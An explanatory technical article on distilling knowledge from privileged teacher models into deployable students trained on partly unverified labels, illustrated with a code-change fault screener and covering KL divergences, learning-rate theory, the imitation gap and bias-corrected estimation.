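# Training weaker deployable models from partly unverified labels with privileged teachers

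## What the teacher knows, what the student may use, and which labels have been checked

A classifier usually learns from labelled examples, and its developers often have more to work with during training than the finished model will have in use. They may have a larger model that is impractical to deploy, or records that do not yet exist when the finished model must make a decision. Training with a privileged teacher is a family of methods for passing on some of the benefit of these extra resources. A teacher model uses them to produce training targets, and a student model learns from those targets and is then deployed without the teacher.

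For example, a software company might want a small model to read each code change before it goes live and estimate whether it introduces a fault. The company has 10,000 past changes, each labeled "faulty" or "clean". Engineers ran tests and experts reviewed the code for 500 of them, so those labels are verified. Nobody has checked the other 9,500 labels. The company also has a large model, the teacher, which can read each past change alongside its test results and the bug reports from the following months. When a developer submits a new change, the small model, the student, sees only the change itself.

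Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes one such screener, Diff Risk Score, a version of the company's Llama language model fine-tuned to score code changes for the likelihood of a production incident. Meta reports that the tool let engineers ship more than 10,000 changes with minimal impact on production during a 2024 partner event, when a code freeze would previously have held them back.

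The student may use the input $x$, which is the code change. The privileged information $x^*$ consists of test results and later bug reports, which are available during training but not when the student is in use. The true label $y$ is whether the change introduced a fault, and the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ is the label in the company's database. The company treats $\tilde{y}$ as equal to $y$ for the 500 verified changes. For the rest, the two may differ, and these errors are called label noise.

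### How good an unverified label is

Many of the 9,500 unverified labels are probably right, but how many depends on where they came from. Companies rarely have people investigate every old change, so a program often writes the labels. The usual one, the SZZ algorithm, starts from a commit (a recorded change) that fixed a bug, finds the lines that the fix altered, and blames the bug on whichever earlier commit last touched those lines. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that routine renaming or refactoring breaks this logic. They cite work by Herbold and colleagues in which only about half of the blamed commits had introduced a bug. Another group they cite refined such labels with a classifier, and 14.3% were still wrong on average. The errors are not random, because the algorithm blames whoever last tidied the code for bugs that were already there.

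*IRJIT* (2022), a paper on predicting defects as changes arrive, explains that a change is labeled "clean" once a waiting time has passed without anyone finding a defect, so the label may turn out wrong later. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes Cabral and Minku, who measured delays from one day to over 11 years before a defect was found, with medians typically near or below 90 days. They considered 90 days a good compromise for the waiting time, but in a project whose median delay is 90 days, half of the defects that people eventually find would still be labeled clean at that point.

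The check covers only 500 labels, mostly because good evidence takes a lot of work to produce. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence ladder" for security flaws. A label is only a claim that a flaw exists, a patch helps locate it, and a working exploit shows that an attacker can trigger the behaviour, at least in the environment where the exploit was run. One benchmark team the paper surveys processed roughly 2,500 sources and 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and ended up with 23 working exploits.

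Even the strongest checks also provide weaker evidence for a "clean" label than for a "faulty" one. One test that triggers a fault establishes that the fault exists, but after a hundred passing tests, some other input might still trigger one. A "verified" label has passed a procedure the company trusts for the task, but that procedure can be wrong.

### Capacity, information and better labels

The large model in this example has two advantages over the small one that are easily confused. It has more capacity, so it can fit more intricate patterns, and it has more information. It could have a third advantage if the company trained it mainly on the 500 verified changes but trained the small model on all 10,000 recorded labels.

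A student needs different things to benefit from each of these advantages. If the teacher is larger but reads only $x$, everything it has learned is a function of the code change, and a big enough student could compute the same function. If the teacher reads $x^*$, no student of any size can reproduce the part of its judgement that depends on a bug report, except where the code gives a clue to what the report will contain. Better-checked labels put the target closer to $y$, so any student that can use $x$ well can benefit from them without being larger or having extra inputs.

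To learn which advantage produced the improvement, the company would have to vary one at a time: the large model on $x$ alone, a small model with $x$ and $x^*$, and each with and without the verified labels. Researchers have not always done this. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) re-examined published gains from privileged information and found they could match them by training the ordinary model for longer, or by replacing the privileged input with a constant. A constant carries no information, so something other than privileged information had produced the improvement in those cases.

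Bug reports need extra care because the company may use the same report both to write the recorded label and as the teacher's $x^*$. The teacher could then reproduce the label without looking at the code, and its targets would add nothing to the label. A crash log that shows which lines failed is more promising because it connects the outcome to something in $x$.

### Why the company cannot just run the teacher

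Cost and speed make it hard to run the large model on every change, even though it is much better informed. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a model serving many users faces much stricter limits on latency (the wait for each answer) and computation than a model in training does. A full test run may also take hours, and a developer wants the warning now. Privacy can be another obstacle, because bug reports may contain customers' data that the company might allow in a closed training job but not in a tool every developer uses.

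The remaining obstacle is time, since the bug reports don't exist yet when the developer submits the change. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe a model that has to predict, before an operation, how the patient will be three weeks after it. The files of earlier patients also record complications during the operation and symptoms in the weeks that followed. In another of their examples, a pathologist's report would help to classify a biopsy image, but surgeons in the middle of an operation cannot wait for one. Provodin and colleagues have the same problem in online retail, where a click would help a lot in predicting whether a customer will buy but comes only after the model has made its prediction.

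Cheaper hardware may remove the obstacles of cost and speed. It does nothing about a bug report from next spring.

### Distillation

The standard way to get the teacher's judgement into the student is distillation: training the student to match the teacher's outputs. A classifier computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible answer $i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

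$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. In ordinary training, the target is a hard label, a single answer with probability 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. A soft target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Soft targets preserve the difference between a change to which the teacher gives a 55% chance of being faulty and one to which it gives 98%, even if both have the hard label "faulty".

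With more than two possible answers, the student can also learn how the teacher ranks the less likely ones. Suppose the screener must also name the kind of fault, and the teacher's logits are 4 for logic error, 2 for memory error and 0 for clean. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At $T=2$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Training uses a higher temperature because it keeps the order the same but gives the student a stronger signal about this ranking. The student returns to $T=1$ for use.

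Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large teacher network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set despite having seen none in training. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. The teacher and student received the same kind of input, so these results are evidence about capacity but not about privileged information.

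When labels are available as well, the student can learn from both. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, use a loss that, for one example and with the recorded label as the hard target, reads

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde{y}, q) + \lambda\,\ell(s, q), \qquad \ell(t,q) = -\sum_i t_i \log q_i$$

where $q$ is the student's set of probabilities given $x$, and $s$ is the teacher's soft target. The imitation parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts against the record. Hinton and colleagues' version also applies the temperature to the student's outputs in the second term, and multiplies that term by $T^2$, because the gradients (the signals that adjust the student) from soft targets shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. They generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard labels.

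Since cross-entropy is linear in its target, the loss of Lopez-Paz and colleagues is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the recorded label and the teacher's prediction. Suppose the record wrongly lists a change as "clean", and the teacher, given a bug report, assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fault. With $\lambda = 0.7$ the student's effective target is $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, which is still a warning, but with $\lambda = 0.4$ it is 0.36, and the change passes. The formula uses the same $\lambda$ for every example, whether or not its label has been checked. A company that knows which 500 labels it can trust would probably want to give more weight to the record for those and to the teacher for the rest.

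That only helps if the teacher is right more often than the record. *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) studies a closely related arrangement, in which a teacher too large to deploy learns from a small labelled set and then labels a much bigger unlabelled one for the student. The teacher's mistakes add label noise to the student's training data. In one test with small colour photographs, 7,500 labelled and 40,500 unlabelled, a student trained only on the pictures the teacher had labelled correctly did better than one trained by ordinary distillation, although it had fewer pictures.

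### Forward and reverse KL

Matching the teacher exactly is often impossible, and then it matters how the loss counts the mismatch. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and it has two directions. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

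Suppose the teacher gives a change a probability of 0.60 of being a logic error, 0.39 of being a memory error and 0.01 of being clean. Suppose also that the student is so limited that it can only spread its probability evenly or commit to the logic error. The divergences, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Student's probabilities (logic, memory, clean) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
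| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL favours the even student, and reverse KL favours the committed one. Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the committed student for giving the memory error so little probability. That term alone is $0.39 \times \ln 39$, about 1.43. Reverse KL weights each option by the student's own probability, so it penalises the even student for putting a third of its probability on "clean", which the teacher considered very unlikely. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the common names for these tendencies, mode-covering for forward KL and mode-seeking for reverse KL. Neither is safe in general. The even student is far too likely to call the change clean, and the committed student almost never warns about memory errors.

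If the student can match the teacher perfectly, both measures can reach zero and the choice of direction does not matter. Privileged information makes a perfect match harder, because two changes may look alike in $x$ but have very different bug reports. Even a student as large as its teacher then cannot match the teacher's answers on both.

Cross-entropy against soft targets differs from the forward KL only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so the distillation loss above already uses the forward direction. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent methods for language models often use the reverse KL instead, with better reported results. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the reverse KL becomes equivalent to the forward KL as the teacher's distribution approaches a flat one,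 which limits the reverse KL's preference for commitment. This is a theoretical limit, and the paper's experiments with large language models showed no such effect on average.

### Where the idea comes from

Vladimir Vapnik first proposed the idea, as "hidden information", in an afterword to the second edition of one of his books. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed it under the name "privileged information". They started from human teaching, in which a teacher supplies explanations, comments and comparisons along with the examples. Each training example becomes a triplet $(x, x^*, y)$ instead of a pair, where $x^*$ is the privileged information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on that paper, summarises an experiment in which the task was to tell 5s from 8s in images of 10 by 10 pixels. The privileged information was an expert's poetic description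 of each training digit, which the researchers turned into 21 numbers for qualities such as aggressiveness and stability. In this early work, the "intelligent teacher" is whoever supplies $x^*$ and need not be a model.

Distillation began as a more practical effort to shrink models. Hinton and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that a single small model could capture the knowledge of a large ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, including Vapnik, then combined the two lines of work in a procedure they called generalized distillation. It trains a teacher on $x^*$, computes the teacher's soft targets, and trains a student on $x$ with the mixed loss. They tested it on synthetic and real data. Their teacher takes only $x^*$ as input, whereas the company's teacher, like the one in Provodin and colleagues' formulation,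 also takes $x$.

Their framework also shows how much the two earlier methods differ. It reduces to Hinton's when $x^*$ is the same as $x$ and the teacher has much more capacity than the student. It reduces to Vapnik's when $x^*$ is a different description and the teacher has much less capacity than the student. A simple teacher is enough in that case because a description such as a pathologist's report is much easier to classify than a grid of pixels.

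In work on language models, the teacher's advantage now often comes only from privileged information, not from greater capacity. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes self-distillation, in which the teacher and student come from the same base model and only the teacher sees the privileged information. Even then, more information does not always help. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a complete solution can be a poor guide for a student that has already started on a different approach.

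All of this assumes that the teacher is ahead of the student in some respect, but the supervisor can also be weaker, as when a small model or a person labels data for a more capable model. A student that imitated such a supervisor perfectly would copy its mistakes. The hope is that the student ends up better than the labels it learned from. This result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

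## Theory: when a teacher's extra information can reach the student

Suppose two code changes look identical to the small model, but one caused an outage and the other caused no trouble. The large model, which can read the bug reports, gives the first a 0.9 probability of being faulty and the second 0.1. The small model has to give both the same probability. If it is trained with cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities, the loss is lowest when it predicts their average, 0.5.

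The law of total expectation makes this general. With $Y=1$ for a faulty change and $Y=0$ for a clean one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,X^*]\;\big|\;X\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

The inner expectation is the prediction of a perfect privileged teacher. The outer expectation averages that prediction over everything the bug reports might contain, given the code. The right-hand side is what the student would learn from unlimited correct labels alone. So a perfect teacher doesn't change the student's ideal predictor and can only help the student reach it with less data.

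### How much data a teacher saves

Suppose half of all changes that look like $x$ are faulty. Their true labels are 0 or 1, with a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The teacher's targets are 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, each 0.4 from the mean, so their variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Averaging over $n$ examples divides both variances by $n$, so $n$ teacher targets give as good an estimate of the fault rate as about $(0.25/0.16)n \approx 1.56n$ labels. With 100 such changes, using targets instead of labels reduces the typical error from 5 percentage points to 4.

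The missing 0.09 is $0.9 \times 0.1$, the variance in the outcome that remains after reading the bug report. This variance affects the label but not the teacher's target.

If the bug report completely determines the label, the teacher's targets are 0 and 1 and have the same variance as the labels, so the student gains nothing from reduced variance. If the teacher's target hardly depended on the bug report, its variance would be close to zero and a single target would almost be enough. But that target would already nearly equal $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, which is what the company is trying to learn. The practical value of $x^*$ is that it can make the teacher's own task easier to learn. The variance calculation assumes the teacher has already learned that task, because it treats the teacher's probabilities as correct.

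If the teacher is wrong by $b$ on average, its targets have a squared error of $b^2$ that more data does not remove. Its advantage over clean labels ends when $b^2 + 0.16/n = 0.25/n$, which gives $n = 0.09/b^2$. That is 100 similar changes for a teacher that is off by 3 percentage points, and 9 for one that is off by 10 points. With more similar changes than that, clean labels are better, if the company has them.

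### Information about who labelled what

Privileged information often concerns the label more than the example: who wrote it, how long they took, or which program produced it. Call this $a$. A teacher that knows $a$ can predict the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ more accurately, but averaging over $a$ gives

$$\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(\tilde{y}\mid x,a) = p(\tilde{y}\mid x),$$

which is the distribution of the noisy labels that the company started with.

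For example, suppose that 80% of the changes that look like $x$ are faulty. Experts labelled half of these changes, always correctly. A program labelled the rest and missed half of the faults, though it never flagged a clean change. The teacher predicts a "faulty" label with probability 0.8 for the changes experts labelled and 0.4 for those the program labelled. A student that sees only the code learns the average, 0.6, instead of the true 0.8. The variance argument still applies, since the recorded labels have a variance of 0.24 and the teacher's targets only 0.04. But the lower variance is harmful here, because it lets the student learn the wrong probability from a sixth of the data.

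To get 0.8, the company has to stop averaging. It could have the teacher predict what an expert would have recorded for every change, and train the student on those predictions. This works in the example because someone knows that the experts are right, and because the choice of which changes to send them did not depend on which were faulty. Neither fact is contained in $a$. If experts only looked at a change after an outage, their records would overstate the risk of similar changes. If the experts and the program missed the same kind of fault, no value of $a$ would recover it.

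Another way to use $a$ is to give doubtful labels less weight. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, tested this on 50 points in a plane, whose true class depended on whether they lay inside or outside a circle. They corrupted training labels near the circle and used a noisy measurement of each point's distance from it as privileged information. They specified in advance, correctly, that labels were less reliable near the circle, so those labels influenced their classifier less. It beat an ordinary classifier on clean test data, but the advantage shrank to nothing as they made the distance measurement less accurate.

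### The claim of a faster learning rate

The variance argument gives a constant factor such as 1.56. Vapnik and Izmailov make the much stronger claim that a teacher can significantly accelerate learning. They propose that it can do so in two ways, by correcting the student's measure of similarity between examples and by transferring its knowledge directly.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues restate the mathematics behind this. For a classifier $f$ chosen from a class $\mathcal{F}$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

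$$R(f) \le R_n(f) + O\!\left(\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}| - \log\delta}{n}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

$R$ is the expected error on new data, $R_n$ is the error on $n$ training examples, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the capacity of the class, measured by its VC dimension. The problem is separable if some classifier in the class makes no training errors, and then $\alpha = 1$. For hard, non-separable problems, $\alpha = \tfrac12$. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples at the fast rate ($\alpha = 1$) help as much as a million at the slow rate ($\alpha = \tfrac12$).

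The privileged information is supposed to move a problem from the slow rate to the fast one. A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin, gives each training example a "slack", a measure of how badly it violates the margin. If a teacher supplied the slacks, the corrected problem would be separable. Lopez-Paz and colleagues find it "quixotic" to expect a teacher to know such numbers, so the method, SVM+, estimates them from $x^*$ with a correcting function. The fast rate then depends on two assumptions: that the privileged information is highly informative about which examples are difficult, and that a correcting function with much less capacity than the student's own boundary is enough to extract that information.

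For distillation, Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue in a similar way, but they assume the rates. The student alone learns at $n^{-1/2}$, the teacher learns at $n^{-1}$ because its representation is better, and the student learns from the teacher at $n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ somewhere between $\tfrac12$ and 1. Adding the errors gives

$$R(f_s)-R(f) \le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_s|+|\mathcal{F}_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon_l+\varepsilon_t,$$

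where $f_s$ is the student, $f$ is the true function, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error the teacher's class cannot avoid, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the error left when the best possible student imitates the teacher. This improves on the student's own bound if the teacher is simple, both leftover errors are small and $\alpha$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. They conclude that a teacher helps most when data is scarce.

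The argument for expecting $\alpha > \tfrac12$ is that a soft target holds more information than a hard label. This is plausible, but in the code example better targets only cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.16, and the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A faster rate needs a stronger condition, such as targets that the student's inputs almost determine. The term $\varepsilon_l$ is also a problem when the teacher has access to $x^*$. In the code example, the best student's squared error against the true labels is 0.25 and the teacher's is 0.09. This difference of 0.16 remains however much data the student gets, so the bound guarantees very little, even though the student does benefit.

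### A bound on what the information is worth

Vapnik's guarantees apply to particular algorithms. Bokov and colleagues wanted a guarantee that does not depend on the algorithm. They distinguish the potential of privileged information, which is how much better a model could do if it kept using $x^*$, from its realization, which is how much of that improvement remains without $x^*$.

They use PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a model drawn at random from a distribution $\rho$ over models. Someone fixes a prior distribution $\pi$ before seeing any data. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the true error is then below an increasing function of

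$$\langle r\rangle_\rho + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\log(1/\epsilon)}{\lambda},$$

where $\langle r\rangle_\rho$ is the average training error and $\lambda$ sets how much the fit to the data counts. The bound is low if $\rho$ fits well without moving far from the prior. The distribution that minimises it gives each model $h$ its prior weight times $e^{-\lambda r(h)}$, and the minimum depends on a single number, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}[e^{-\lambda r(h)}]$. $Z$ is large if many of the models favoured by the prior fit the data.

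Bokov and colleagues compute $Z$ for models that never use $x^*$, and $Z^*$ for models that always do. They prove that the models with $x^*$ have the lower bound exactly when

$$\Delta Z = \log Z^* - \log Z > 0.$$

The improvement in fit has to be larger than the penalty for choosing from a richer set of models. A developer can estimate $\Delta Z$ from training data before committing to a model.

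To deploy the result, the developer needs a rule that converts each model that uses $x^*$ into one that doesn't, for instance by averaging over the likely values of $x^*$. Let $D_T$ be the resulting increase in training error. The deployed model's bound is guaranteed to be lower than the ordinary model's if $\Delta Z > \lambda D_T$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $\Delta Z = 5$, a conversion that raises training error by 3 percentage points meets this condition, because $100 \times 0.03 = 3$, but one that raises it by 8 points does not.

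Bokov and colleagues point out that a smaller upper bound on a model's error does not mean the error itself is smaller. They give a stricter, two-sided test for whether one model has a smaller error than another, which compares the highest plausible error of the first with the lowest plausible error of the second.

Their experiments support the part about potential. In one, they fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters to only 8 points, with each point's true cluster as the privileged information. $\Delta Z$ had a correlation of 0.911 with the improvement on test data across different degrees of overlap between the clusters, with 14 random datasets for each degree. In the circle experiment, $\Delta Z$ and the gain in accuracy also fell together. But the bounds require a loss with a maximum value, and the losses in both experiments had none, so $\Delta Z$ indicated improvement without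 guaranteeing it. In both experiments, the models with and without $x^*$ shared the same parameters, so dropping $x^*$ required no further conversion. Neither experiment therefore tested the harder half of the theory, which concerns how much a difficult conversion loses.

### Conditions for foundation models

Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, apply the idea to models that make predictions from tables. Such a model trains on a huge number of synthetic tables and can then label rows in a new table without further training. A program generates each synthetic table, so the developers know exactly how the data was produced, but they don't normally use that knowledge in training. Ding and Akoglu instead give the model an encoded description of that program during training.

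They prove that the best achievable risk with this information, $R^*_{PI}$, is strictly below the best without it, $R^*$, when three conditions hold. A teacher that uses the information must do at least as well as the best ordinary model, the ordinary class of models must be able to match such a teacher, and the table must leave some uncertainty about the program that generated it.

However, the lower risk $R^*_{PI}$ belongs to models that take the privileged description as an input. Ding and Akoglu present the theorem as a gain at test time without it, and their proof does not establish that. Its central step is

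$$R^*_{PI} \le R(h^{\psi}) < R(h^{\text{Bayes}}) \le R^*,$$

where $h^{\psi}$ knows the generating program $\psi$ and $h^{\text{Bayes}}$ is the best possible predictor from the table alone. A deployed model has only the table, so its risk cannot be lower than that of $h^{\text{Bayes}}$. The condition that makes the information valuable, that the table does not reveal the program, is also what stops the student from recovering it in full. What the deployed model can do is get closer to $h^{\text{Bayes}}$ than a model of the same size would after the same training.

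Ding and Akoglu have a companion theorem for summary statistics, such as each column's mean and variance. These statistics add no information, because they can be computed from the table, but providing them spares the model computation that it does poorly with a fixed number of layers. They are also available when the model is in use, so they are not privileged information in the usual sense.

The experiments fit the more modest reading. One part of the model learned to reconstruct the description from the table, and during training Ding and Akoglu gradually replaced the true description with this reconstruction. On held-out synthetic tables, the resulting model after 900 rounds of training significantly outperformed an ordinary model after 1,500. On 57 real datasets, they found no significant difference between their model at 650 rounds and the ordinary one at 920. This suggests that their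 method reduces training time, but it is weaker evidence because a test can miss a real difference.

### The imitation gap

So far, the teacher has supplied predictions, and averaging correct predictions gives a correct prediction for a student who knows less. This doesn't hold for actions, because the average of correct actions can be a terrible action.

Suppose one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points and the other hides a trap that subtracts 10. Looking through a window first subtracts 1 point and reveals which door has the prize. The teacher is given the prize's location, so it opens the correct door at once and scores 10. The student is not given the location. In the demonstrations, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to pick a door at random, for an average score of 0. The student's best strategy is to look through the window and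 then open the correct door, which scores 9. The teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to look, so more demonstrations would not help.

The student's loss from copying actions that only make sense with information it lacks is called the imitation gap. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term for the difference between the teacher's and the student's behaviour. They prove that if the student can represent any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that depends only on its own observations, perfect imitation gives

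$$\pi^{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(S)\;\big|\;f(S)=o\big].$$

Here $S$ is the full state of the world and $f(S)$ is the part of it that the student observes. This is the law of total expectation again, applied to actions.

In their own example, there are four doors. Opening the first requires a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives 2, and the remaining two give $-2$ each. The informed teacher always gets 2, and a student that knows the code but not which door gives 2 can get 1. A student that imitates the teacher opens one of the three uncoded doors at random, for an average reward of $-2/3$. Starting with imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) does harm here, although it is often a good way to train an agent. The student must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, which is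 practically impossible if the code is long.

The damage can also be less obvious. Weihs and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor, sees only a short distance, and has to reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student imitating it steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the student sees one step ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking steadily to one end, and turning back if the goal is not there, would take an average of 19.

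Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student learns mostly by imitation in states where this prediction succeeds and mostly by reinforcement learning elsewhere. At the two doors, the auxiliary network can do no better than 50–50, so the student would explore and could discover the window. They report that ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two on a suite of 13 tasks, including grid worlds and navigation through simulated homes. They also varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, and found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own.

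### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, in which a language model writes an answer and a copy of the model with extra information scores each token. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher also reads the student's whole answer, including the tokens after the one it is scoring. The paper proves that even a teacher that always succeeds may have nothing to pass on to the student.

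The proof uses a simple task. An answer is a string of $T$ bits, and the verifier accepts it only if all the bits are the same. The untrained student picks each bit by a fair coin toss. Two of the $2^T$ strings pass, so the student succeeds with probability $2/2^T = 2^{1-T}$.

The teacher receives the complete string that the student has written, reads its last bit, and recommends that bit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own answer this way, it would produce all zeros or all ones and always succeed. But whenever the student chooses a bit, the last bit has not yet been generated and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, given what the student has written so far. The teacher's recommendation therefore averages to 50–50 at every position, which matches what the student was already doing, so distillation does not update the student.

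For $T=10$, the teacher always succeeds, and the student succeeds with probability $2^{-9}$, or 1 in 512, both before and after training. For $T=20$, the student's probability is 1 in 524,288.

The training loss would give no hint of what was wrong. Feng and colleagues show that the divergence between teacher and student splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_U\,\|\,p)\big] = I(A;U\mid H) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

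$H$ is the text so far, $U$ is the privileged information and $A$ is the teacher's next token. The teacher's distribution over that token is $q_U$, the student's is $p$, and $\bar q$ is the average of $q_U$ over $U$ for a given $H$. The expected divergence between teacher and student splits into two terms, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q_U\,\|\,p)] = I(A;U\mid H) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)]$. The first term, the mutual information, measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on information the student lacks. Only the second term can teach the student anything. In the bit-string task, the divergence is $\log 2$ at every position and all of it is in the first term, so a large disagreement between teacher and student is not evidence that the student has something to learn.

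The student in this example has all the ability and information it needs. It could choose the first bit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds and requires no knowledge of the future. It would even learn to do this if it trained on strings written by the teacher, because every later bit in those strings matches the first. It fails when the teacher instead gives advice on strings the student wrote, because the earlier bits in those strings contain no information about the teacher's choice. The proof therefore shows that this way of using a privileged teacher can fail, but it doesn't establish how often real tasks behave like this example.

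Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which the teacher's extra information does help the student. The teacher helps if its advice, averaged over the privileged information, shifts probability towards tokens from which the student, continuing on its own, is more likely to succeed. Suppose a student is equally likely to try two methods, which lead it to success 60% and 20% of the time, so that it succeeds 40% of the time overall. Depending on the reference solution it has read, the teacher gives the better method a probability of 0.9 or 0.3. Although 0.3 is worse than the student's own 0.5, the average is 0.6, and a student that adopts this average succeeds 44% of the time.

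### Must the student be able to reconstruct the help?

These results suggest that a teacher's help transfers only if the student can reconstruct it from its own inputs. Whether this holds depends on what the student is supposed to reconstruct.

The student can benefit from the privileged information without reconstructing it. In the code example, the student cannot tell which changes have damning bug reports, yet it learns as much from $n$ targets as from $1.56n$ labels. Lopez-Paz and colleagues consider training a model to predict $x^*$ from $x$ and then using both, but they doubt this is sensible because predicting an oncologist's report from a biopsy image is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous.

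The proofs support a narrower rule about the teacher's answers. When a student minimises forward KL or cross-entropy against those answers, its target is their average given the student's own inputs, and any variation around that average is lost. Weihs and colleagues prove this for a student that can represent any policy. Feng and colleagues extend it to students that can represent only some policies, which get as close to that average as they can.

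With reverse KL, the ideal student instead matches the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the teacher assigns 0.99 to half of the changes that look alike and 0.5 to the other half, the ordinary average is 0.745, but a student trained with reverse KL would predict about 0.91. Even unlimited data and a perfect teacher would not correct this overconfidence.

Even if a student can reconstruct the teacher's answers, copying them may be a bad idea. For example, suppose a driving teacher can see around a blind bend but the student cannot. The road is clear 95% of the time, and the teacher then drives fast, which gains 1 point. Otherwise it slows down and scores 0. Hitting an obstacle at speed loses 100 points. The student can predict the teacher's action with 95% accuracy, but if it always drives fast, it loses about 4 points per bend on average. It should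 slow down every time. A method such as ADVISOR, which relies on imitation where the teacher is predictable, could wrongly favor imitation here.

Beyond this, the rule is a generalization from cases. The corridor experiment and Ding and Akoglu's reconstructed descriptions both fit it, but they come from small simulated worlds and one type of model for tables. None of the proofs covers a student that stops training early, or one whose internal representations improve as a side effect of having a teacher. Feng and colleagues' condition, that the average advice improves the student's chances, comes closer to what a developer needs to know. Checking it directly would require many completed attempts from each point in an answer and a verifier reliable enough to score them.

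## Statistical corrections for data in which only some labels are verified

The software company can measure its teacher's average error by running the teacher on the 500 verified changes and comparing its labels with the verified ones. This shows how often the teacher errs and in which direction, so the company can correct for similar errors among the 9,500 unchecked changes. Adding more unverified data would not remove the average error.

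### Subtracting the teacher's average error

Suppose the company wants to know what share of the 10,000 changes were faulty. The teacher flagged 62% of them. Among the 500 changes that the company picked at random and verified, the teacher flagged 60%, but only 52% were faulty. It wrongly flagged 10% of the 500 and missed faults in another 2%, so it overstated the fault rate by 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

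With $f(x)=1$ if the teacher flags a change and 0 if it does not, $N$ changes in total and $n$ verified ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{\text{all}} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{verified}}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average, however bad the teacher is, as long as the verified changes are a random sample of the whole, their labels are correct, and the teacher was not trained on them. A teacher usually makes fewer mistakes on changes it was trained on, so if the company used some of the 500 verified changes for training, it has to measure the teacher's errors on the rest.

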